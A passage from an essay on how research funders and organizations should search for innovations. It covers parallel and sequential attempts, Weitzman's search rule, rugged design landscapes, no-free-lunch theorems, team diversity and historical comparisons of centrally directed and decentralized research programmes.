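Each attempt is worth less than the one before it. A funder who has to commit to all of them at once should keep adding attempts until the next one is worth less than its cost, *c*. With V = 100 and c = 2, the results are:

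| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Best number of attempts | Chance of at least one success | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 97% | 86.9 |
| 10% | 16 | 81% | 49.5 |
| 5% | 18 | 60% | 24.3 |
| 2% | 0 or 1 | 0 or 2% | 0 |

When *p* is 50%, the first attempt is worth 50 and the value halves with each further attempt, so the sixth is worth only 1.6. When *p* is 10%, the first attempt is worth only 10, but the value falls by just a tenth each time, so the sixteenth still just covers its cost. At 2%, even the first attempt only breaks even. In this example, more uncertainty therefore justifies more attempts only until *p* falls to about 5%.

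Near that point, a small disagreement about *p* greatly changes how many attempts are worth paying for. Someone who puts the chance at 5% should pay for 18 attempts, while someone who puts it at 2% has no reason to pay for any. Under deep uncertainty, neither can show the other is wrong.

### Attempts that share a premise

Ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, will produce at least one success about 65% of the time. Now suppose the attempts are ten drugs that block the same protein, and there is a 50% chance that the protein has nothing to do with the disease. If each drug has a 20% chance of working when the protein does matter, its overall chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one drug works falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 45%. Adding more such drugs could not raise that chance above 50%, because they would all fail if the protein didn't matter.

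With the same values of *V* and *c*, the funder should now stop at 8 drugs instead of 16, because a ninth drug aimed at the same protein would be worth 1.7, less than its cost. A drug that had the same 10% chance but relied on a separate premise would be worth 5.8. Even with a 4% chance, such a drug would be worth 2.3, so the funder should prefer it to another drug aimed at the same protein.

### Nelson's prototypes

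Before he developed the theory of routines with Sidney Winter, Richard Nelson studied how the US Air Force could develop weapons more cheaply. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) concluded that the case for parallel projects was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance and was very unsure which design was best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. The Air Force could then start several projects and drop most of them before the expensive stage.

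In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) retells a numerical example from Nelson's 1961 article on the subject. A prototype fighter costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The test has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which will need another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design will need another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force takes one design forward, choosing a good one if testing has revealed any.

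With a single prototype, the expected cost of the fighter is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two, the cost falls to $88 million and the time to 50.8 months. The second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average, because there is a 24% chance that the first design is poor and the second is good, which saves $50 million. A third prototype saves only $7.2 million on average, so it is not worth building for the cost savings alone. If each month of delay costs $1 million, a good design saves another $30 million by shortening development, and the third prototype becomes worth building.

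The Air Force gains from the second prototype only because it can drop one design after the test. If it completed both, it would spend $180 million on average. According to *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, though, a buyer may sometimes do well to develop several systems completely and compare their performance and production costs before awarding the production contract. This makes most sense when production costs far more than development, as it would for a large fleet.

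In *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969) used studies of actual projects and a computer simulation to examine how managers make such choices. They found that managers could collect the cost and benefit figures they needed, and suggested that ignoring them was expensive. *Structuring the NP Pipeline* (2012) compared pharmaceutical firms' actual development programmes with the most profitable number of approaches, given each approach's cost, chance of survival and expected profit. In the cases studied, firms tended to pursue too few. That conclusion depends on the estimated chances of survival and on how correlated the failures are, since the most profitable number is smaller when drugs tend to fail together.

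### All at once or one after another?

Scherer, an economist who had worked on weapons development, objected that Nelson had not considered building prototypes one at a time. If the Air Force builds a second prototype only when the first disappoints, and a third only when the second does, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the total is about $146 million, against $137 million for building three prototypes at once. Building them one at a time is better when a month of delay costs sufficiently less than that.

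Scherer also thought Nelson should have measured the cost of delay by the benefits lost while the buyer waits. The more valuable the finished product, the more a developer should spend on parallel attempts to get it sooner.

Developers can also combine the two methods. In one of Scherer's calculations, each trial costs $1,000, takes a year and has a 1% chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. A firm that has to run all its trials in the first year does best with 108, which give it a 66% chance of success. If it can spread them over two years, its best plan is to run 87 in the first year and, if those all fail, another 87 in the second. Its chance of success rises to 83%, and it makes substantially more profit, although the expected time rises from 1 year to 1.42 years. Allowing a third or fourth year adds little profit.

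Scherer concluded that the less likely a single attempt is to succeed, the more parallel attempts a developer should make. But in his own figures, when a success was worth only $7,500 a year, no plan made a profit at a 1% chance of success.

These calculations assume that a failure teaches nothing except that the attempt failed. When attempts share a premise, a failure is also evidence against the premise, which favours trying them one at a time. In the protein example, someone testing drugs this way should give up after ten failures. By then the chance that the protein matters has fallen from 50% to about 10%, so the next drug is worth slightly less than it costs. If the drugs' chances of success were independent, each new drug would still be worth 10, however many had failed.

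### When a few successes earn most of the money

We have so far assumed that every success is worth the same, but in practice a few innovations earn far more than the rest. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations accounts for between 48% and 93% of total profits, depending on the sample. This raises the value of extra attempts, because the best result matters more than the average. If only the best result is useful, and each attempt has a one in ten chance of yielding 100 and otherwise yields nothing, a second attempt adds 9 on average. It would add nothing if every attempt yielded exactly 10, even though the average yield per attempt is the same.

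Scherer simulated a related case, in which a firm can sell every different product it finds. He modeled the firm's attempts as darts thrown at a board of 100 possible payoffs, where hitting the same payoff twice earned nothing extra. About half of the payoffs were $1,000 or less, but the largest on each board averaged about $335,000. He repeated the simulation on 40 boards, varying the number of throws and the cost per throw.

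At $4,000 a throw, a player with perfect aim would make 29 throws on average, each at a payoff worth more than its cost. A player throwing at random did best by making at least 100, so foresight saved at least 71 throws in this example. The random player still made money because the rare large payoffs covered the cost of the many throws that earned little.

The results at higher costs are less reliable. At $6,000 a throw, the average profit peaked at 20 throws, fell, and then reached a higher peak at 50. Each throw is less likely than the last to hit a new payoff, so the dip between the peaks must be due to chance. Scherer thought the 20-throw games had been particularly lucky. A few huge prizes can distort an average even over 40 boards, and a firm has far fewer projects from which to judge whether its strategy is working.

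### Weitzman's rule for the order of search

A searcher who can try only one thing at a time also has to decide where to begin. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined a research department choosing between two new production processes, of which it will use at most one:

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | 15 | 20 |
| Development time | 1 period | 2 periods |
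| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise 0 |
| Value if developed alone, at 10% interest a period | 55.5 | 19.7 |

The department should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker, safer and better on average. If omega fails, the department can still turn to alpha. If it starts with alpha and saves 100, it will stop without finding out whether omega would have saved 240.

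Weitzman found the best order by giving each option a "reservation price". This is the guaranteed reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between accepting it and paying to try the option with that reward to fall back on. Ignoring interest, the reservation price *z* is the value at which the expected gain above *z* equals the cost of trying the option. For omega, 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z), so *z* is 140. For alpha, 15 = 0.5 × (100 − z), so *z* is 70. Interest reduces these figures to about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha. Omega's falls more because it takes longer, but it is still higher.

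The searcher should try the option with the highest reservation price first and work down the list. She should stop when the best result so far exceeds the reservation price of every remaining option. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains that she can fix the order before starting and only has to decide along the way when to stop. If every option offers the same prize, she should begin with the one that has the highest chance of success per dollar.

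The rule favours long shots because a searcher with a fallback loses little more than her costs when one fails. The advantage can be small, as starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha is worth 55.9. If the department could fund only one project, it should choose alpha.

Weitzman proved the rule only for independent options that the searcher tries one at a time and cannot abandon halfway. He thought that, other things being equal, a searcher might do well to start with an option whose result reveals something about the others. He expected something like his rule to hold in more realistic cases, but admitted this might be wishful thinking.

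### Can rivals duplicate too much?

A funder who pays for every attempt has a reason to stop at the right number, but rivals racing for a prize may not. In the earlier case, with V = 100, c = 2 and p = 10%, suppose the first firm to succeed collects the full 100 and every successful firm is equally likely to be first. Another firm will enter as long as its own expected winnings exceed 2, even though much of what it wins would otherwise have gone to another firm. As a result, 49 firms will enter instead of 16. At least one is almost certain to succeed, but together they spend 98 for an expected gain of 99.4. That leaves an expected surplus of 1.4, compared with 49.5 from 16 attempts.

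The number of firms that enter depends on how much of the benefit the winner can keep. If the winner keeps 40 of the 100, 16 firms will enter, which is the right number. If it keeps 30, only nine will. A market can therefore make too few attempts as well as too many. Arrow argued that inventors collect only part of an invention's value, so too few attempts is a real possibility.

Rivals may also choose projects that are too similar. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) models two firms choosing from a range of projects. The closer their choices, the more often they succeed or fail together. Society needs only one success, but each firm wants to be the one that succeeds. Dasgupta and Maskin proved that the firms will choose projects that are more similar than is best for society, but only for two evenly matched firms and under particular assumptions about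 costs and outcomes. Their broader conclusion, which they called tentative, is that competition leads to too many duplicate discoveries.

A simple example shows why rivals might choose methods that are too similar. Two firms use the same standard method, which has a 30% chance of working for both and otherwise fails for both. Success is worth 100, split equally if both succeed, so each firm expects 15. The second firm could switch, at no extra cost, to an unusual method with an independent 17% chance of working. This would raise the chance that at least one firm succeeds from 30% to 41.9%, and so raise the firms' combined expected winnings by 11.9. But the first firm would gain more than that whole amount, with its expected winnings rising to 27.45, while the second firm's would fall slightly, to 14.45. The second firm therefore keeps to the standard method.

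The sociologist Robert Merton documented many cases in which scientists working independently made the same discovery. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that some duplicate discoveries are bound to happen whenever parallel research is worthwhile, so they do not prove that researchers are duplicating too much work. In the example with 16 attempts, at least two succeed almost half the time, even though 16 is the best number of attempts.

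Their result compares rivals with an ideal planner who knows each project's chance of success and how closely the projects are linked. Real planners know less, and a firm or agency might keep all its teams on the standard method because its managers are sure it will work. Scherer says one organization's trials may be correlated for this reason, since it may favour certain broad technical approaches over others.

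But a single funder can guard against this by backing approaches that rely on different premises, including some it thinks unlikely to work. It can also share the lessons of each failure with the remaining teams, which rivals with secrets to protect often won't do. In all these formulas, *n* is the number of attempts, whether they belong to one owner or many. Scherer notes that a single firm, a government agency or a whole market can run parallel paths. Governments have funded several approaches at once in wartime and vaccine programmes.

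## When does improving the best current design lead to a dead end?

Weitzman and Scherer treated each attempt as a separate bet. Engineers more often start from the best design they have, change one thing and keep the change if it helps. They can end up with a design that no small change will improve, even though a much better one lies several changes away.

People usually picture this problem as a landscape in which each design is a place, its height represents its quality, and its neighbours are the designs one change away. A design that is better than all its neighbours is a local peak.

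Suppose a product has three features, each either absent (0) or present (1). That makes eight possible designs, with these invented scores:

| Designs | Score | Best single change leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.5 | nowhere better |
| 001, 010, 100 | 0.4 | 000 |
| 011, 101, 110 | 0.3 | 111 |
| 111 | 0.9 | nowhere better |

A climber tests every one-digit change, makes the best one, and repeats until no change improves the design. It ends at 111 from half of the starting points and at 000 from the other half. If five climbers start from designs chosen independently at random, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) that at least one reaches 111. If all five start from 000, perhaps because they have copied the same successful product, none reaches 111.

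Someone who knows the whole table can go straight to 111. A single climber tests 5.5 designs on average, and five climbers who don't share results test 27.5 in total. Knowing the table saves those tests, but it doesn't lead to a better design than the one the lucky climbers found. Testing all eight designs would also have found 111, with fewer tests than five climbers use on average. Testing every design becomes impractical as products get more complicated, since 30 features allow over a billion designs.

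Partial knowledge can lead an engineer to miss the best design. Suppose she has tested all seven designs other than 111 and found that each added feature lowered the score by exactly 0.1. She predicts that 111 will score 0.2 and doesn't build it, but it would score 0.9. Market competition can have a similar effect. If the worst performers close first, they will be the firms selling designs with two features, which are one change away from 111.

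### Why parts that depend on each other create peaks

The biologist Stuart Kauffman developed the NK model, which generates landscapes with as many peaks as a researcher wants. A design has N parts, each of which comes in two versions. Each part's contribution to the design's score depends on its own version and on the versions of K other parts. The model draws a random contribution between 0 and 1 for each combination of these versions, and the design's score is the average of its parts' contributions.

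When K is 0, a climber can improve each part separately, so there is only one peak and every climber reaches it. When K is N − 1, every part depends on all the others. Changing one part then gives every part a new random contribution to the score, so neighbouring designs have unrelated scores. A design beats all N of its neighbours with probability 1/(N + 1), so the average number of local peaks is 2ᴺ/(N + 1). That is 2 peaks for three parts, about 93 for ten and nearly 50,000 for twenty.

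Real products fall between these extremes. An aircraft maker that wants larger engines under the wings may also need longer landing gear for ground clearance. A firm that tests one change at a time will reject both, because the engines sit too low without the new gear and the new gear only adds weight without the engines.

Levinthal's *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997) applied the same idea to firms, treating a firm's form as a set of attributes that affect one another's value. In his simulations, a firm's form at its founding had a lasting effect because it influenced which peak the firm found. Tightly coupled firms, whose attributes interact strongly, often failed when the environment changed, but those that managed a wholesale "reorientation" were much more likely to survive. Loosely coupled firms gained no such advantage from reorienting, since they could adapt by small steps.

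The model qualifies the case for market selection. Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) point out in a comment on Levinthal's work that local adaptation and selection drive firms to the nearest peak, which may be far from the best one. A market gains from having many firms only if they start in different places or search in different ways.

A searcher can also escape a peak by changing several things at once. In *Simulating short- and long-term evolutionary dynamics on rugged landscapes*, Trujillo, Banse and Beslon (2021) designed a model to simulate long waits followed by bursts of evolution. It combines single mutations with inversions, which reverse a whole stretch of a genome. The waits are unsurprising, because a large blind change is less likely to improve a design the better that design already is. An engineer who understands how engines and landing gear interact can change both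 together without waiting for luck.

### When the objective points the wrong way

Improving the best current design means choosing changes that raise its score, and on some problems those changes lead away from the solution. In a Chinese finger trap, pulling your fingers apart seems like progress but tightens the trap, and you have to push them together first. Lehman and Stanley (2011) call such problems deceptive in *Abandoning Objectives*, where they tested a search that ignored its objective altogether.

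Their task was to evolve a neural network that could steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot had six sensors for nearby walls and four that indicated the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT began with small networks, copied the highest-scoring ones with changes, and gradually added connections. Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of scoring a network:

- **Fitness:** the closer the robot finished to the goal, the higher the score.
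- **Novelty:** the score was the average distance between the robot's finishing point and the nearest finishing points of other robots, including those in an archive of earlier novel ones.
- **Random:** the score had nothing to do with what the robot did.

The runs differed only in how they scored networks, and each could test up to 250,000 networks. In a maze of medium difficulty, fitness search and novelty search both succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 tests on average and fitness search about 56,000. The harder maze had dead ends close to the goal, and robots had to move away from the goal before they could reach it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, fitness search in 3 and random scoring in 4.

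The algorithm also evolved controllers for a two-legged walking robot. Over 50 runs, the controllers from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance. Selection for distance often got stuck on controllers that lunged forward and fell over, whereas novelty search soon exhausted the different ways of falling and moved on to other behaviours.

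Ignoring the objective worked partly because Lehman and Stanley chose a useful definition of novelty. When they instead counted two robots as different only if the robots finished at different distances from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. The outer walls also helped by limiting where a robot could go. When the researchers removed two of these walls, robots could score well on novelty by wandering into empty space, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for fitness-based search.

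The fitness score was a poor objective for a maze because it measured distance in a straight line. Distance along the corridors would have been a much better guide, though calculating it would have required a map. The experiment therefore shows that a bad objective can be worse than none, which is a narrower conclusion than the title *Abandoning Objectives* suggests. Lehman and Stanley deny that novelty search is simply "better". They suggest using it to find a rough solution, then using an objective to refine that solution.

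*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* makes the broader claim that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps a searcher choose a direction. This is plausible, since nobody knows which steps lead to an invention that doesn't exist yet. But a maze built to be deceptive can't show how often engineers face deceptive problems.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

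If ignoring the objective sometimes works best, perhaps no method of search is better than any other. A famous theorem seems to say so. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Let P(d | f, m, a) be the probability that algorithm *a* sees the sequence of scores *d* after testing *m* different designs on problem *f*. Then for any two algorithms,

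Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where each sum runs over all possible problems *f*.

Suppose, for example, that each of eight designs is either good or bad. There are then 256 possible tables listing which designs are good. After someone has tested seven designs, exactly two tables fit the results, one in which the eighth design is good and one in which it is bad. Earlier in the search, too, each untested design is good in exactly half of the tables that still fit. If all the tables are equally likely, past results therefore don't help a searcher choose what to try next, and one who always moves toward worse designs will do as well on average as one who moves toward better ones.

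Blind search would match informed search if every problem were equally likely, because informed search would have no pattern to use. According to *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016), that assumption puts most of the weight on nearly random problems. The paper suggests assuming instead that a computer program generated the problem, which gives more weight to problems with some pattern.

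Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain exactly when the averages are equal for a given set of problems. All the problems must be equally likely, and any shuffling of the scores among the designs must produce another problem in the set. They conclude that sets of practical problems are unlikely to meet the second condition. Wing design doesn't meet it, because similar wings have similar lift, and shuffling the Wrights' measurements would destroy that pattern.

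The theorem is still a warning to planners. Wolpert and Macready stress that knowing a problem has structure doesn't justify any particular algorithm. The searcher has to know what that structure is and build it into the search. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, adds that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on. The engineer who predicted 0.2 for design 111 had built in the wrong structure, and she would have done better picking designs at random.

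The theorem doesn't do much to support the case for markets either, because a thousand rival firms amount to one more search algorithm, with the same average performance as the rest. Performance in the theorem depends only on the number of different designs tested, which leaves out the effort of thinking and any time that rivals save by testing in parallel.

### Can a mixed team beat the best performers?

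Searchers with different methods may get stuck in different places. In the eight-design example, suppose a second searcher can only switch all three features at once, keeping the result if it is better. Over all eight starting points, its final score averages 0.525, while the climber's averages 0.7. But if the climber goes first and the second searcher takes over where it stops, they reach 111 every time, whereas a second climber taking over there would make no progress.

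Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, found a similar effect in a simulation. They arranged 2,000 points in a ring and gave each a random value. Each problem-solver was a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20, such as 12, 4 and 13. It tried each step in turn, moved whenever the new point had a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps led to one. From the 6,840 possible lists, Hong and Page formed one team of the ten that did best alone and another of ten chosen at random. The random team found higher values on average.

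They explained that the best performers tend to be alike. They also offered a theorem, which makes four main assumptions:

1. Every problem-solver sometimes fails to find the best point when working alone.
2. Wherever one problem-solver gets stuck, another can find an improvement.
3. One problem-solver is better on average than all the others.
4. Several copies of a problem-solver do no better than one.

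Under these assumptions, a large enough random team will almost certainly beat an equally large team of the best performers drawn from a big enough pool.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She illustrated the theorem with six problem-solvers, each assigned to one face of a die. A group picked by fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, who by assumption always succeed together. The best fifty from 10,000 throws will almost certainly all be copies of the single best problem-solver, who sometimes fails. Thompson called the theorem trivial and said it had no bearing on hiring, because employers can't choose among thousands of clones. She also found a counterexample to the theorem as published, in which two points have the same value.

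Thompson is right that Hong and Page's theorem assumes most of what it concludes, but her criticism of their simulation is less convincing. Hong and Page measured diversity by counting the positions in which two lists differ. When Thompson reran the simulation with teams that scored the maximum on this measure, they did worse than the typical random team. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness, not diversity.

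But the diversity measure treats the lists 10, 6, 17 and 17, 10, 6 as completely different, although problem-solvers using them get stuck at the same points. Both lists were among the ten best in Thompson's own run. Those ten used only 10 of the 20 step sizes between them, while the random team she printed used 19. On a random landscape, a point is higher than 10 others one time in 11 and higher than 19 others one time in 20, so the best performers would get stuck at about 182 of the 2,000 points and the random team at about 100. Thompson's test discredits the diversity measure, but having more step sizes to try at a dead end still explains the result.

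The result may not apply far beyond this simulation. Because the values are random, problem-solvers have no pattern to understand, and being the "best" means little. On smoother landscapes with the other settings unchanged, teams of the best performers outperform diverse teams, though enlarging the pool of methods can favour diverse teams again. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when.

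Page replied to Thompson, but *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) rejects his defence and revises the assumptions to prove the opposite theorem, that "ability trumps diversity". A research director can't use either theorem to find out whether her best engineers would all get stuck at the same point.

Each member of the simulated teams started from the best point its teammates had found, whereas rival firms often keep such findings secret. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) used simulations and experiments to compare people who built on a predecessor's solution with people who worked separately and then kept the best result. The better arrangement depended on the solvers' skill and the problem's complexity. A team may also be unnecessary, since one searcher who knew how to both climb and switch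 all three features would reach 111 alone.

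## Have centrally directed or decentralized research systems innovated more?

Several economists have turned to the historical record because formulas and simulated teams can't show how real research systems perform. Nobody has run the same project both under a single director and among rivals, so in every comparison the countries, laboratories or programmes also differ in other ways that could explain the result.

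### Capitalist and socialist economies

János Kornai, a Hungarian economist who studied socialist planning, concluded in *Innovation and Dynamism* (2010) that capitalist economies had produced every revolutionary new product for civilian use, and that socialist economies had produced, at most, some new military ones. One arguable exception is synthetic rubber, which the Soviet Union was manufacturing on a large scale by the early 1930s.

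Soviet planners had to write most innovations into annual and five-year plans, because factory managers had little reason to introduce them on their own. A manager's bonus depended on meeting an output target. Stopping a production line to install a better machine put that year's bonus at risk, and the planners might respond to any gain by raising the next year's target. Nobody outside the plan could set up a competing factory to try the machine.

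Soviet industry lacked both independent groups searching for innovations and a reward for searching, and Kornai's comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The Soviet Union was also poorer than the United States, faced Western export controls, and put many of its best engineers to work on weapons. A list of products that changed daily life also favours countries whose firms tried to sell to consumers.

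Germany is a better test, because its eastern and western halves shared an engineering tradition until 1945. In the late 1960s, East German engineers built prototypes of a more modern successor to the Trabant, the country's small two-stroke car. The ruling party's leadership stopped the project, and the factory was still making a very similar car when the Berlin Wall fell. The engineers had produced a variation, but they had no other carmaker or investor to take it to. Central direction was not the only difference between the two halves, though, since the Soviet Union dismantled many East German factories after the war and many skilled people left for the West before 1961.

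### Who made the major inventions?

Comparing inventors within market economies removes some of these differences. John Jewkes, an Oxford economist, studied the origins of about sixty twentieth-century inventions with David Sawers and Richard Stillerman. The Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market organization, reprinted his summary as *The Sources of Invention* (1958). He attributed more than half of the inventions to individuals, meaning people who worked for themselves or in places such as universities that let them choose their problems.

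Two musicians laid the groundwork for Kodachrome colour film. The jet engine came from outsiders and airframe designers, and the established engine makers joined only later. Large firms also had successes, including nylon at du Pont and the transistor at Bell Telephone Laboratories. No one working in Russia after the 1917 revolution contributed to any of these inventions.

Jewkes's finding that individuals made more than half of the major inventions means little unless we know how many individuals were trying to invent. *The Economics of Invention* (Nelson, 1959) reports a study by Jacob Schmookler in which private individuals held about 39% of a representative sample of then-recent American patents. This suggests that individuals made a larger share of major inventions than of patented inventions overall. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different periods and Jewkes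 counted university scientists as individuals. Jewkes also left out development, the long and often expensive work of turning an invention into a usable product.

A much larger study found evidence in favour of organized laboratories. Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2024), in *Inventing Modern Invention*, digitized records of about 1.6 million American patents and linked them to census records and surveys of industrial laboratories. They found that patents combining technologies in radically new ways increased rapidly in the 1920s. Industrial laboratories produced a disproportionate share of these patents, especially when teams filed them.

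A new combination may be useless, and the firms with laboratories may simply have hired the most inventive people. The new system also drew on a narrower range of inventors, with far fewer women and immigrants. Still, the evidence from Hartog and colleagues makes it hard to believe that organized research produced only minor improvements. But the laboratories belonged to many companies that chose their own projects, so this evidence doesn't support central direction of a whole economy.

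### Parallel lines inside directed programmes

Supporters of central direction often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in about three years. General Leslie Groves ran it for the US Army, with one overriding goal and exceptional priority for money, materials and scientists. But he and his advisers pursued several methods at once. The managers of Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020 to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, also backed several approaches.

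| Problem | Approach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Separating uranium for a bomb | Gas centrifuge | Managers dropped it as a production method in late 1942 |
| | Electromagnetic separation | Worked, and supplied the final stage of enrichment |
| | Gaseous diffusion | Worked, after long trouble with the porous barriers |
| | Liquid thermal diffusion | Enriched uranium only slightly, but fed the other plants |
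| Bomb design | Uranium gun | Worked at Hiroshima |
| | Plutonium gun | Los Alamos abandoned it in July 1944 |
| | Plutonium implosion | Worked in the New Mexico test and at Nagasaki |
| Covid-19 vaccine | Messenger RNA | US regulators authorized Pfizer–BioNTech's and Moderna's in December 2020 |
| | Virus that cannot replicate | US regulators authorized Janssen's in February 2021, but never AstraZeneca's |
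| | Protein with an immune booster | US regulators authorized Novavax's in July 2022, but never Sanofi and GSK's |
| | Virus that can replicate | Merck dropped its candidate in January 2021 after weak immune responses |

The plutonium bomb shows the value of researching a backup approach. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of nuclear material into another. In 1944, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory found that plutonium from a reactor gave off so many stray neutrons that a gun-type bomb would blow itself apart before most of the plutonium had reacted. A small group had been working since 1943 on implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. The laboratory moved much of its staff to implosion and could build on the group's work instead of starting almost from scratch.

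The methods developed in parallel to enrich uranium were useful together. By 1945, engineers were passing uranium through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation. The formula for parallel attempts would have undervalued the extra plants because it counts a second success as adding nothing.

Operation Warp Speed was less centralized than the Manhattan Project. The companies owned their vaccines and competed to finish first, and Pfizer paid for its own development, although the government ordered doses in advance. Their approaches were correlated, because all of these vaccines targeted the virus's spike protein.

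Apollo's managers made more of their choices on paper. In 1962 they compared flying to the Moon directly in one huge rocket, assembling a spacecraft in Earth orbit, and sending down a small lander from lunar orbit. They chose the lander and never built the alternatives. However, they paid two companies to develop different designs for the lander's descent engine, and dropped one in 1965.

The Soviet lunar programme had more rivalry at the top than Apollo and did worse. Its chief designers competed for money and political support, and all four test flights of its N1 rocket failed between 1969 and 1972. The engineers had never fired the complete first stage on the ground. The programme also started later than Apollo and had less money, so rivalry may not have been the main cause of its failure, but it wasn't enough for success.

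Both space programmes drew on ideas that independent enthusiasts had worked out earlier. Jewkes points out in *The Sources of Invention* that a Russian schoolmaster published fundamental work on rockets in 1903, and a mathematics teacher in Transylvania followed in 1923. Young German amateurs continued the work between the wars before the army took it up, and governments then did work that the amateurs could not have afforded.

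### Lasting effects of wartime research

Beyond the Manhattan Project, the United States paid for applied wartime research in many other fields through the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). According to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), the OSRD signed over 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth roughly $7.4 billion in today's money. Its director, Vannevar Bush, thought parallel programmes essential in the early stages of research. In a passage that Nelson quotes, Bush argued that they cover every line of attack and stimulate researchers through competition.

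Gross and Sampat (2023) found in *America, Jump-Started* that OSRD funding helped create clusters of technology firms across the country, along with more high-tech start-ups and jobs, and that these effects lasted until at least the 1970s. The funding also permanently shifted American innovation towards the technologies it supported.

This is good evidence that a government can change where and in what fields people innovate. It is harder to say whether the change was for the better, because the same scientists might have invented other things if the office had left them alone. The OSRD set military goals but left much of the research to outside contractors, so its record doesn't reflect central control alone.

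### Fighter planes that departed from the plan

Even with a clear military goal, directors have often been poor at predicting what they would end up building. Burton Klein, an economist at RAND, studied about fifty military research and development projects. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, compared six American fighters with their original plans:

| Departure from the plan | Fighters, out of six |
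|---|---|
| Different engine | 4 |
| Different electronic system | 3 |
| Extensively modified airframe | 5 |
| Essentially a different aircraft | 3 |
| Quite different military role | 3 |

Only one fighter kept both its planned technology and its planned role. Even that one became less important than intended, partly because a fighter the Air Force had begun for another purpose could already do the job about as well. In a larger group of 24 weapon systems, only three ended with the engine their planners first chose.

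Klein contrasted developing a fighter with building a bridge, where engineers mostly choose among options they already understand. Fighter developers have to discover which options are any good, so he compared them to detectives eliminating suspects. Testing something early was often the best way to find out. A jet engine could cost more than $150 million to develop, but a preliminary model costing $5 million to $15 million could greatly improve predictions of its performance. In almost all the outstanding programmes he examined, developers had started with a loose idea of the finished system, tested hardware early and tried several solutions to the hardest problems.

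In a comment published with the paper, Scherer objected that people had caused most of the departures. One fighter, for example, went through four engines. The first went to an aircraft with higher priority. The second fell a year behind schedule, and the manufacturer didn't want to make the few the Air Force needed. The third was a stopgap until the fourth was ready. Everyone had known from the start that the fighter might use any of them. Scherer guessed that difficulties nobody could have foreseen or avoided accounted for less than 30% of the overruns in time and cost he had studied.

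Klein replied that problems look foreseeable once someone has solved them. He also denied that the military had changed its plans mainly to make small improvements at leisure, because the fighter it pushed hardest changed the most. Neither man published enough detail about the projects to settle the disagreement.

They disagreed about the remedy as well. Extra prototypes will help if developers are learning how the technology behaves, but will help less if managers are exaggerating what a design can do or changing their priorities. Scherer added that parallel projects spread the best engineers thinly, and that he had seen managers, overwhelmed by the number of options, cause costly delays. So a director may be justified in limiting the number of alternatives even when he or she knows that the plan is wrong.

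### Why some planned economies could experiment

A government can also allow for experiments by letting one region try something first. Yingyi Qian, Gérard Roland and Chenggang Xu used this idea to explain why China introduced market reforms by local experiment, whereas Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union tended to change everything at once. Their model compares two ways of organizing an economy. In the U-form (unitary form), each ministry runs one function or industry for the whole country. In the M-form (multidivisional form), each region runs most functions for itself.

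Any reform involves tasks that have to fit together, known in the model as "attribute matching". A new crop might need different machinery and a different delivery schedule, for example. Under the M-form, a regional official who oversees all three can adjust them to one another. Under the U-form, officials in separate ministries have to send the details to the centre, and some information gets lost on the way. But the M-form gains less from specialization and has more trouble making the regions' choices compatible, as Qian, Roland and Xu (2005) point out in *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations*.

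A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters for experiments. Suppose a country has two regions, and a reform has a 50% chance of being good. A good reform earns each region $10 million a year, and a bad one costs each region $20 million. One year is enough to find out whether the reform is good.

If the government introduces the reform everywhere, it expects to lose $10 million in the first year. It keeps the reform only if it is good, so it expects to gain $10 million in the second year and come out even. If it tries the reform in one region first, it expects to lose only $5 million in the first year and gain the same $10 million in the second, so the trial is worth $5 million. But if each ministry has to run two sets of rules at once, and the confusion costs $6 million, the trial is no longer worthwhile.

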